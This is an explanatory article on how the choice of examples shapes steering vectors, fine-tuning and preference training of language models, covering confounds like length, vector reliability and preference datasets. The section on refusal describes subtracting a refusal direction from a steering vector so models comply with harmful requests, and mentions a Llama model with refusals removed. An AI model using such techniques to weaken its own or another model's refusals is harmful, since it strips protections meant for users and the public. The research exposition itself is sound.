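# How the choice of reference examples shapes behavioral interventions on language models

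## What are reference examples, and where do they enter an intervention?

Large language models are computer programs that continue text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Their developers often want to change how a model behaves, for example to make it politer or less willing to help with a crime. Because the behavior they want is very hard to write as a formula, they show it through examples, and a training method or a calculation picks up whatever sets those examples apart. The *reference set* is the collection of examples that defines the wanted behavior in such an intervention, or in one case a model used in place of examples. The model being changed can also pick up other traits of the examples. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that some of the company's models began mentioning goblins after it had rewarded a playful, nerdy personality.

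This section uses a hypothetical case throughout. Developers want a more polite model, so they collect polite examples. They don't select for length, but the examples are all long because polite writers add greetings, thanks and explanations.

### Training and activations

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

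Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens to pretrain a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions they published. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents well but is poor at answering people. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and responds by asking the same question about Germany and Italy.

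Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. Preference training usually follows, in which developers indicate which of two answers is better and training moves the model toward the better kind. Many recipes, including Olmo 3's, then train the model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

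As a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called *activations*. A typical model has a few dozen layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token and passes it to the next layer. The activations differ with every text, even though the weights stay fixed after training. Instead of changing the weights, an intervention can alter the activations while the model is writing.

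### Contrastive pairs

A *contrastive pair* is two texts, one showing a behavior and one not, whose activations researchers compare. A pair for politeness might show the same customer's question answered once courteously and once brusquely. Researchers commonly write these pairs by hand, though language models can now write them too. In one method that Lambert describes, a strong model takes the name and description of a trait and writes some instructions that elicit the trait and others that suppress it.

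The calculation is short. Researchers run every text through the model, note the activations at one layer, and take a difference of averages:

steering vector = (mean activation over texts with the behavior) − (mean activation over texts without it)

A *steering vector* is a direction added to a model's activations to make a behavior more likely, or subtracted to make it less likely. A multiplier sets the strength. Two versions recur in the literature. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition computes the vector from a single pair and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the result at every position as the model writes.

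Averaging tends to cancel out differences that vary at random from pair to pair, such as the topic or the customer's name, but it keeps any difference between the two halves that recurs in every pair. If the courteous replies are always longer, the vector points toward both courtesy and length, and averaging cannot separate them. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, name length, syntax and answer format among the ways the two halves often differ. Their method builds contrasts from lists of clue words and discards any pair of lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.

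### Demonstrations

The demonstrations for SFT can come from people or from other models. OpenAI relied on people for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and assembled demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, some from users and some written by the contractors. Three years later, OpenAI referred to ideal responses "written by humans or existing models" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Lambert's textbook describes open recipes with around a million examples, most of them generated by stronger models.

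SFT uses the same calculation as pretraining but normally applies it only to the answer. Training shifts the weights so that each token of the demonstrated answer becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The answer's tokens include the "thank you", the third paragraph, and the marker that ends the answer. That marker always comes late in the developers' polite examples, so the model learns to write long answers as well as polite ones. The demonstrations also include no brusque answers for comparison, so nothing in them indicates which of their shared traits the developers wanted to teach.

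### Preference pairs

A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The marks only rank the two answers against each other, so both may be wrong, the chosen one less so.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, divide the making of such a dataset into choosing prompts, answers and labels, and different parties can make each choice. Prompts often come from users or contractors, and answers typically come from models. Labels may come from paid annotators, from users who click on the reply they prefer, or from another model. Sometimes nobody compares the two answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of the pairs behind Olmo 3, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B, a fairly large model, and the rejected answer came from a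 far smaller model in the same family. The developers exercised their judgment there by choosing the two models.

Developers can use the pairs in two ways. The older way is to train a *reward model*, which learns from the pairs to score answers. Under the usual formula, the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The language model then answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable.

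*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other way, known as DPO, which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

In the running example, the chosen answers are polite and long, and the rejected ones are curt. A reward model could rank every pair correctly by counting words, and reinforcement learning would then train the model to write longer answers. DPO has no explicit scorer, but the same ambiguity remains, because making long answers more probable also satisfies the pairs. Length is a familiar problem in practice. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long chain of reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the preference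 data with respect to length to encourage concise answers.

### The reference policy

Both ways of using preference pairs normally involve a second model. The *reference policy* is a fixed model, and training penalizes the model under development for departing from it. ("Policy" is the word in reinforcement learning for whatever selects the next action, here the next token.) The *KL penalty* is a cost that grows with the difference between the two models' output probabilities; KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of such differences. With the penalty in place, reinforcement learning maximizes

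reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. In practice the software takes the answers that the model writes during training, works out how probable each answer is under both models, and charges for the gap. An answer that is very improbable under the reference policy is therefore expensive, however high its reward. DPO has no separate penalty term. It measures the probability of each answer relative to its probability under the reference policy, and β does the same job there.

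The penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model is accurate only on such text, so a language model whose output is very different can get high scores for bad answers. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also keeps answers varied.

A reference policy is a model, but it belongs among the reference sets because earlier examples shaped it. Developers most often use the model after SFT, though Lambert notes that a version from an earlier round of reinforcement learning can also be used. The SFT model's probabilities reflect both the demonstrations and the earlier pretraining text. The connection to examples can be even closer when no SFT model is available, because Rafailov and colleagues then train a reference policy on the chosen answers from the preference pairs themselves.

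Suppose the developers notice their problem with length and replace the preference pairs with better ones, in which many of the polite answers are short. If the reference policy was produced by SFT on the old demonstrations, it still assigns short polite answers a low probability. The KL penalty then penalizes the model for moving toward those answers, so the old demonstrations still influence the model after the developers have discarded them.

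### Erasure and retain sets

Some interventions remove something from a model, such as a dangerous skill, a bad habit or, in an image generator, a painter's style. The people doing the erasure choose words, prompts or texts to represent what they want to remove. Many methods also need an *anchor concept*, which the erased concept is redirected to. For example, after the erasure, a prompt that names a painter might produce the same sort of picture as the word "painting". The *retain set* contains examples of what the model must keep.

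A common design changes the model's weights to bring its response to the listed items close to its response to the anchor concept, while changing its responses on the retain set as little as possible.

Developers who want a politer model could try to erase rudeness. Their list of examples to erase would consist of brusque replies, all of them short. The anchor would be courteous replies, all of them long, and the retain set might well come from the same archive of long answers. A reply such as "No, we close at five" is short but not rude. It resembles the examples on the list, and the retain set includes nothing like it, so the erasure may make the model worse at giving such replies without any sign of this in the examples the developers check.

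### Three faults

The long polite examples illustrate a *confound*, a trait that happens to accompany the wanted behavior in the reference set. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single reward number can be treated as a sum of scores for separate concepts, if those concepts are independent. Some of them may only correlate with the preference labels, without anyone having meant to reward them. Here, length would have its own score, separate from the one for politeness. The remedy is to include short polite answers and long rude ones, so that length no longer goes along with politeness.

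A set of examples has a *gap in coverage* when it never varies along an axis that matters. Movva and colleagues describe a dataset in which the two answers to each prompt either both express secular values or both express traditional ones. Such a dataset cannot measure a preference between the two, whoever the annotators are. A careless fix for a confound can create a gap. If the developers trimmed every answer, polite or rude, to a hundred words, length would no longer correlate with politeness, but the pairs would also contain no information about how long a polite answer should be, and the model would fall back on habits from earlier training. Confounds and gaps are hard to tell apart in a set of demonstrations because it has no rejected answers. If every demonstration is polite and long, length accompanies politeness and also never varies.

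With a *wrong target*, the examples record what someone liked instead of what the developers wanted. Annotators asked to pick the politer of two answers may pick the one that agrees with the customer, because agreement is pleasant to read. Their labels then accurately record their taste. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. Collecting more pairs from the same annotators under the same instructions would only record the same taste more precisely, so the developers would have to change the instructions, the annotators or the labels.

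Nobody can find these faults by reading a hundred thousand pairs. A common aid is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which splits activations or text embeddings (lists of numbers that each represent the content of a whole text) into many features, each ideally one readable concept. It learns to rebuild the original numbers from a handful of active features at a time, which pushes each feature toward a distinct meaning. Movva and colleagues apply an SAE to the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in a pair. The resulting features are the dataset's measurable preferences, and we can list them before anyone labels the pairs. An axis missing from the list may be a gap in coverage. The features that also predict the labels are the expressed preferences, but this part of the analysis is less conclusive. If warm greetings predict the chosen answer, the annotators may have wanted greetings,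 or greetings may have accompanied something else they wanted. A model can learn to greet people warmly in either case, and the dataset doesn't show whether the developers want it to.

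## How much does a steering vector depend on the pairs it was computed from?

Researchers compute a steering vector from its examples by subtraction and averaging, without training. This makes it easier to trace an unwanted trait from the reference set to the result than with other interventions.

### From pairs to a vector

Many experiments on steering use multiple-choice questions, because the two answers to a question make a ready contrastive pair. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrate the method with honesty. The question is whether the sky is often blue, "Yes" is the answer that shows the behavior, and "No" is the one that doesn't. They compute the vector in three steps:

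1. Append "Yes" to the question, run the model on the text, and record the activations at one layer, at the position of the answer. Do the same with "No".
2. Subtract the second list of numbers from the first. The result is the difference for one pair.
3. Repeat this for a few hundred questions and average the differences.

To apply the vector, they add it to the activations at the same layer while the model processes a new prompt:

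steered activation = activation + λ × steering vector

With the multiplier λ at 1, the addition moves the average "without" example exactly to where the average "with" example lies.

They measure the effect on the model's *logits*, the raw scores for each possible next token before conversion to probabilities. They subtract the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behavior, then measure how much steering changes this difference. If the difference decreases, the vector has pushed the model away from the intended behavior on that prompt.

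Shuffling which positive text is paired with which negative one doesn't change the vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Braun (2025) points this out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the joint paper. Writing examples in pairs helps only because it ensures that the two halves cover the same questions.

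### What averaging leaves in

Suppose developers write 100 pairs for politeness, and the polite text is the longer one in 80 of them and the shorter one in 20. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every pair differ in length by the same amount, and call that amount one unit. The average then contains

(80 × 1 + 20 × (−1)) / 100 = 0.6

units of length. If every pair also contributes one unit of politeness, the vector consists of 1 part politeness and 0.6 parts length. Doubling λ doubles both.

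Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't lower the figure, because 800 out of 1,000 also gives 0.6. It only reduces the random error around that figure. If the developers draw pairs at random from a source in which the polite text is longer 80% of the time, the typical error is 0.08 with 100 pairs and 0.008 with 10,000. To bring the figure to zero, they could write 60 more pairs in which the polite text is shorter, or drop 60 of the original 80. The length differences have to sum to zero, so a few pairs in which the polite text is much shorter could offset many in which it is slightly longer.

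Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, describe the same arithmetic in real activations. Their paper is mainly about choosing the layer at which to steer. Their datasets pair a question with the answers "Yes" and "No", and sometimes "Yes" shows the behavior and sometimes "No" does, depending on how someone phrased the question. The question is the same on both sides of a pair, so it cancels. What remains is

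difference for one pair = behavior term ± t

where t is what the word "Yes" contributes to the activations minus what "No" contributes. The sign is plus when "Yes" shows the behavior and minus when "No" does. Nguyen and colleagues call the direction of t the *answer-polarity axis*.

They used about 700 pairs, with t positive in half and negative in the other half, so the t terms cancel in the mean. If "Yes" had been the matching answer in 80% of the pairs, 0.6t would have remained, and the vector would probably have made the model say "Yes" more often to any question. The individual differences still form two clusters of 350, with the same pairs in each cluster at all 32 layers of the model, but the axis that separates the clusters carries almost no information about the behavior.

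This remedy works only for a trait that somebody has thought of and can count. It also cancels only the part of the trait's effect that is the same in every pair. If the word "Yes" affects the activations differently in questions about honesty than in questions about ambition, some of that effect can remain in the steering vector.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) had already found that balancing the answers was not enough to make steering reliable. It tested 40 datasets on two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, and randomized whether A or B, and where relevant "Yes" or "No", stood for the behavior. The vector's effect still varied widely from prompt to prompt in every dataset, and in several it was the opposite of what was intended for almost half of the prompts.

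Part of that variation followed the features they had balanced. The vectors generally worked better when the wanted answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". Whether they worked better toward A or B depended on the dataset. Steering worked better toward B in a dataset about accepting correction, and toward A in one about the model's awareness of what it is. These two features accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

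Tan and colleagues suspected that the vectors had picked up something spurious. The algebra of the polarity axis also allows for the possibility that the average contains no "Yes" direction, but the later layers respond more strongly to the same vector when one answer is the right one. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. Either way, developers can't solve the problem by rebalancing the pairs, because they were already balanced. Correcting for a model's usual tendency to choose answer A wouldn't solve it either, because the bias is in how far the vector moves the answer.

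### Seven kinds of prompt

Tan and colleagues also found that the two models were steerable on mostly the same datasets, which suggests that the examples matter more than the model. Braun and colleagues tested this more directly by presenting the same questions in different ways, using 36 of these multiple-choice datasets and the chat version of Llama-2-7B.

They varied whether each prompt included an appended answer, an opening instruction encouraging or discouraging the behavior, and five worked examples before the question. This left seven of the eight possible combinations, because a pair with none of these elements would have identical halves. For each dataset and prompt type, they computed a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, always in the same plain format.

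All seven prompt types moved the answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly the best. The answers moved the wrong way on about a third of the test prompts, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. If steering worked badly on a dataset with one prompt type, it tended to work badly with the others.

The vectors themselves were often very different. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Vectors computed from the same questions but different prompt types had similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions have similarities close to 0, so the least similar pair was hardly more alike than a random pair.

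Besides the behavior itself, each prompt type probably adds something different to the steering vector. If the two halves of a pair differ by an instruction, their difference includes whatever the model computes when it reads "do this" rather than "avoid this", while if they differ by an appended answer, it includes the answer token. Measuring only the gap between two answer tokens cannot show what else these additions do.

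Braun's thesis identifies two properties of the training pairs that predict how reliable a vector will be. The first is *directional agreement*, the average cosine similarity between the difference between each pair's activations and the steering vector computed from all the pairs. The second is *separability*. Braun projects the activations onto the line through the averages of the two halves, then divides the distance between those averages by the typical spread within a half. Across the 36 datasets, higher values of either property were associated with larger effects and fewer prompts pushed the wrong way.

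Developers can calculate both numbers before steering, so they can use them to reject a scattered set of examples. But the numbers don't protect against a confound. If the polite text is longer in all 100 pairs, the shared length difference makes the pairs agree more and the halves separate more cleanly.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no such relationship. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, punctuation habits, and personas such as pirates and famous scientists, and had a language model grade the free-text answers. The correlation between the grade and the size of the gap between positive and negative examples was −0.045.

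They did not divide the gap by the spread, which may explain some of the disagreement with Braun. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Braun found that the raw differences also tended to be larger in the datasets that steered well. The mix of behaviors could matter more. Steering did badly at impersonating public figures, with an average grade of 51, compared with 89 when the same model was told to play the person. A vector may have a large gap between its halves and still not supply the facts needed to impersonate someone like Marie Curie. For now, the two predictors hold for multiple-choice answers from one model.

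### How many pairs are enough

Braun and colleagues also measured how many pairs a vector needs before it stabilizes. They took 500 pairs from a dataset, computed a reference vector from all of them, and then computed vectors from random subsets, 25 times for each size. In most datasets, similarity to the reference vector exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The datasets that steered well needed fewer pairs. Braun and colleagues report that with only 5 to 30 pairs, vectors of a single prompt type vary enough to hide the differences between prompt types. With 200 to 500, repeated draws give similarities above 0.99.

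Bas and Novak also report that using more examples let them steer harder. With small sets, trait expression peaked at a low multiplier, while with larger sets it kept increasing and text quality collapsed at a higher multiplier. They plot a vegan persona as an example.

A few hundred pairs therefore seem to be enough for a stable vector, at least for questions like these. But stability only means that another sample from the same source would give the same vector. A vector computed from the politeness pairs, with their 80-to-20 split, would stably include 0.6 units of length along with the politeness. Similarly, 250 questions are enough for each of Braun and colleagues' seven prompt types to give a nearly fixed direction, but the directions still differ between types.

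### Description, dialogue and narration

In the multiple-choice experiments, people set both answers in advance. To compute a *persona vector*, researchers instead have the model write the examples. They prompt it to display a trait such as malice, and then its opposite. A second model grades the answers, and only coherent answers that express the intended trait go into the average.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted such vectors from base models, mainly the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The prompts therefore had to be texts that the model could continue. For the trait "evil" they tried three formats:

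- *Description* states that a character called Alex wants to cause harm, and asks what Alex would do on finding a neighbor's wallet.
- *Dialogue* puts Alex in short everyday conversations, after a few examples of how Alex talks.
- *Narration* gives a neutral scenario to continue as a story, after a few example stories.

All pairwise similarities between the three vectors were below 0.5. Both halves of a contrast share the same format, so the format itself should cancel, leaving the way evil text differs from harmless text within that format. As a rough guide, suppose each vector is the sum of a part that all three share and a part of its own, orthogonal to all the other parts. A similarity of 0.5 would then mean that half of each vector's squared length comes from the shared part and half from the part specific to its format.

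The researchers then used each vector to steer the model in all three formats. The table shows how much steering raised the evil score, which runs from 0 to 100. Without steering, the model scored between 1 and 2.

| Vector from | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
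| All three pooled | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

Each vector raised the score in every format, although the effect of the dialogue vector on narration was not statistically significant. The format of the test mattered more than the format of the examples. The narration vector had the largest effect on dialogue, so vectors did not always work best on the format they were computed from. Pooling the examples gave the best result on narration and middling results on the other formats.

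The ranking is tentative. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations mostly between 20 and 35 points. When the researchers repeated the extraction and the grading with a second judge, the dialogue vector was strongest on average instead of weakest. The description vector also produced less coherent text than the others at the same strength, so part of its advantage may come from steering harder. On a second model, Apertus-8B, each test format responded most to the vector extracted from that format, and the dialogue vector was again weak on narration.

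The three vectors also brought out different kinds of evil. A judge sorted the steered answers by motive, and harm as a means to an end was the most common motive throughout. The description vector produced more retaliation for wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little sadism. On Apertus, however, sadism was more pronounced with the dialogue vector. The format therefore affects which version of the trait appears, but its effect in the first model did not predict its effect in the second.

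The pairs also differed in how they were written and filtered. Gemini 2.5 Pro converted the prompts for description, GPT-5.1 helped to write the dialogues, and a Llama model with its refusals removed drafted the stories because leading models would not write them. People then edited the dialogues and stories. The filter kept 72% of the generated pairs for description but only 14% for dialogue. These differences may explain some of the distance between the vectors. The team ran the comparison only for "evil", the trait that was easiest to steer.

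### Is it the direction for the concept?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering vectors are not *identifiable*, meaning that observations cannot single out one vector. In their view, a vector's effect on a model's output cannot justify calling it "the honesty direction" or "the refusal direction", as researchers often do.

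Their argument begins with a small push. If λ is small, adding λv to the activations changes the logits by approximately λJv. Here J is the Jacobian, a table that lists how much each logit changes for a small change in each activation. Now suppose there is some direction u that has no effect on the logits, so that Ju = 0. Then

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

and the vectors v and v + u produce the same output. Any multiple of u would do as well, so infinitely many vectors that point in different directions are equally good at steering. Nobody who sees only the outputs can tell which of them the model uses to represent honesty.

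The algebra is correct, but it assumes that such a u exists. A model has roughly 50,000 logits and a few thousand activations in a layer, so the dimensions don't guarantee that any direction has exactly zero effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the weaker idea that many directions have very little effect. J also changes with the prompt, so u would need to have no effect for every prompt. The formula is also an approximation that gets less accurate as λ grows.

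The paper supports the idea of a large ineffective space by recording activations for 200 prompts and showing that they vary along few directions. But in any model, 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, even when the space has thousands. The measurement also shows only where activations usually vary, while the argument depends on which changes leave the output unaffected. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary could still have a strong effect. The paper acknowledges that it has not shown these rarely used directions to be the same as the ineffective ones.

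The main experiment compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random direction at right angles to it, for five traits in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Automatic classifiers for formality, politeness and similar traits gave the two sets of outputs almost the same scores. With ten random directions per trait, the average difference was about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which by convention is negligible.

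However, the added vector did change the logits. When it was as long as v, the change was 54% to 105% as large as the change from steering with v, whereas a vector from the ineffective space would have changed them hardly at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the change was smaller than the one from replacing v with a random vector of equal length, with ratios between 0.47 and 0.73. Geometry explains much of this difference. Replacing v with an equally long vector at right angles to it shifts the activations √2 times as far as adding a vector of that length, so the ratio would be about 0.71 if all directions mattered equally. The five ratios for Qwen are close to this, between 0.67 and 0.73. Those for Llama are lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, which leaves some room for the proposed explanation.

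In another test, they computed a second vector for each trait from the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a similarity of −0.54, yet the classifier scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Very different directions may have the same effect, or neither vector may have changed the sentiment score much. The test cannot rule out the second explanation because it compares two steered outputs only with each other.

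The experiments show that quite different vectors can produce the same result on a given test of behavior, which is a weaker claim than the theorem. The results for the seven prompt types and those for the three formats independently support this weaker claim. A vector that raises an honesty score may not be the only direction that does, and part of it may have effects that the test did not measure. Low similarity between two vectors is also weak evidence that they correspond to different concepts.

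A component of the vector that does not affect the output is harmless to someone who only wants to steer. It becomes a problem when researchers use the vector to measure how far a text's activations extend along it, because the vectors v and v + u can steer identically and still give different measurements for the same text. A confound such as length is more serious because it does affect the output, but it is also easier to address because a test for length would find it.

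### Refusal, and attempts to clean a vector

To find a direction for refusal, researchers typically compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. A chat model is about to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal are correlated in the examples. Topic can be correlated with both if, for instance, most of the harmful requests are about hacking.

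In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) computed a vector using prompts with very unsafe answers as the positive examples and prompts with safe answers as the negative ones. They expected the vector to make models comply with harmful requests, but found that it contained refusal. On a benchmark that scores compliance with such requests, the steered model scored no higher than the unsteered model in three of four combinations of model and layer.

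They then split the vector into parts. From each activation in the unsafe half, they subtracted the most similar activation in the safe half. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 features on the differences, steered the model with each feature, and had a language model describe what changed. Some features concerned cyberattacks, explosives or disinformation. In every combination, at least one feature concerned withholding an answer, for example by calling the request illegal.

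A likely reason is that they selected the halves by the severity of the answer, so the requests could also differ. A harmful request may prepare the model to refuse even while it processes an unsafe answer. The experiment didn't swap in other requests, so it shows that examples can add refusal to a vector, but not how much a different set would change its direction.

To remove the unwanted part, they subtracted it:

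cleaned vector = v − (v · r) r

where r is the refusal feature, scaled to length one, and v · r measures how much of it v contains. On Qwen2.5-7B, at a layer halfway through the model, the compliance score was 0.018 without steering, 0.057 with the original vector and 0.352 with the cleaned one. At the same relative depth in Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.014 to 0.084. Three quarters of the way through, the gain was small in Qwen, at 0.046 against 0.020, and there was no clear gain in Llama.

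Developers could use the same formula to remove length from a politeness vector if they had a reliable direction for length. This would also remove some politeness unless the two directions were at right angles.

Hiramatsu and colleagues also tested their method on medical text, with general instructions as the negative half. The ordinary vector was a mixture that included cell biology, treatments, references to research and, in one case, frequent use of the word "patients". To measure how mixed a vector was, they had a judge name the main concept it added to each of 128 answers and computed how similar those names were. The ordinary vectors scored between 0.14 and 0.24 in seven of eight cases, and the separated features averaged between 0.29 and 0.55. In the eighth case, the "unsafe" vector scored 0.50 because at that layer of Qwen it was mostly about cyberattacks.

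Some of this improvement comes from filtering the features rather than the autoencoder itself. The researchers kept only features that a panel of judges found relevant and distinct. When they applied the same filter to randomly chosen single differences, the ones that passed were also more consistent than the ordinary vector.

The effect of matching is harder to isolate. Because shuffling partners leaves the average unchanged, matching can help an ordinary steering vector only by changing which texts go into it or how much each one counts. For example, AutoLexSteer discards contrasts whose two texts differ in length by more than two tokens, while looking up the nearest activation uses some negative examples several times and others never. Either way, matching controls for the traits that are matched on, but a trait that differs between all the available positive and negative texts will remain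 in the vector.

A different limit of splitting a vector is that somebody must decide which parts are unwanted. Hiramatsu and colleagues removed refusal because they wanted the model to comply with harmful requests. A developer who computed the same vector in order to subtract it and make a model safer would also want to remove refusal from it, since subtracting the original vector would weaken refusals along with the unsafe content. The choice is less clear for the features about cyberattacks, because subtracting them might also make the model worse at explaining how to defend against such attacks.

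## What does a preference dataset teach besides what its makers wanted?

A steering vector includes every difference that recurs between its two sets of texts. The labels also matter in preference pairs, because a trait that is equally common in chosen and rejected answers doesn't push training consistently in either direction. Movva and colleagues therefore separate a dataset's *measurable preferences*, the consistent differences between its answers, from its *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict which answer won. If many pairs have one answer with emojis and one without, but the emoji answer wins only half the time, emoji use is measurable but the annotators expressed no preference about it.

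### From pairs to a list of preferences

Their method, called WIMHF after the initials of the paper's title, has three steps:

1. For each pair, the researchers subtract one answer's embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, from the other's, and they train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair, and the sign of a feature shows which answer has more of the trait.
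2. A language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if those judgments don't correlate with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features survive.
3. For each surviving feature, a regression estimates how the trait relates to the labels:

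probability that answer A wins = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and β measures how strongly the trait is associated with winning. The regression includes a length term because annotators often favor longer answers and many traits are more common in longer answers. The regression then in effect compares pairs with the same difference in length. This only works if the trait and the extra length don't always occur together in the dataset.

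The researchers applied the method to seven public datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. To see how much the lists leave out, they predicted the labels in five of the datasets, once from the features and once with an ordinary reward model. They scored both by AUC, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing.

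Results for individual datasets varied widely around that average. The features recovered 93% of the gain for LMArena, a website where people question two chatbots and vote for the better answer, but only 30% for HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Part of the gap probably comes from preferences that depend on the prompt, since the features describe only the answers. When the researchers let a predictor based on the full embeddings use combinations of prompt and answer, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

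The list of differences is also incomplete. Increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct entries for one dataset from 24 to 72. If a trait is missing from the shorter list, that is therefore weak evidence that the answers never vary in that trait.

### What the annotators rewarded

The table lists some of the preferences that Movva and colleagues found. The last column shows how many percentage points each trait adds to or subtracts from an answer's predicted chance of winning when the answers are equally long.

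| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

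Annotators fairly consistently liked direct answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. For example, flippant jokes made annotators more likely to prefer an answer on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF.

The disagreement about refusals matters most for safety. In the LMArena pairs where this feature was strongest, the researchers found chatbots correctly refusing toxic requests, often paired with an unsafe response from another chatbot. Voters overwhelmingly chose the other chatbot's response, whereas HH-RLHF's labelers tended to prefer the refusal. Careless labeling need not explain either result. LMArena's voters had typed the requests themselves and presumably wanted them fulfilled, so their votes record their preferences well, but those preferences are the wrong target for a developer who wants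 a safe model.

The result for sustainability has a different cause. The annotators in Community Alignment seem to have rejected irrelevant advice. For example, when someone asks for an elegant outfit for a formal event, the losing answer urges them to rent one for the sake of the planet. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about 75% of the annotators place themselves at the political center or left. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about it. The regression can't distinguish a penalty on irrelevant advice from a penalty on sustainability, because it only finds traits that correlate with the annotators' choices.

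PRISM and Community Alignment show that what a preference dataset can teach depends heavily on which answers the annotators compare. Both projects gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew answers independently from 21 language models, with a setting that makes word choice more random. On topics such as abortion, some of these models gave information and others declined to discuss them, so the pairs measure preferences about tone and refusal. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with "diverse values". Those answers share a style and differ in content, for example in whether they recommend luxury or budget options. The dataset could therefore teach a model little about when to refuse, however carefully its annotators worked.

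### Mixing datasets and changing labels

Developers routinely combine preference datasets, which puts opposite preferences into the same training run. The result depends partly on each dataset's size because, as *AutoMixAlign* (2025) points out, a larger dataset contributes more to the total loss that training minimizes, unless developers reweight it. Suppose refusals win 20% of their comparisons with non-refusing answers in one dataset and 65% in another, and the first dataset has three times as many of these comparisons. In the mixture, refusals win about 31% of the time, so a reward model that scored answers only on whether they refuse would give refusals low scores on every prompt.

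A real reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it might instead learn to reward refusals in conversations that resemble one source and penalize them in conversations that resemble the other. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect a model in unexpected ways, but they did not measure the effect of mixing sources.

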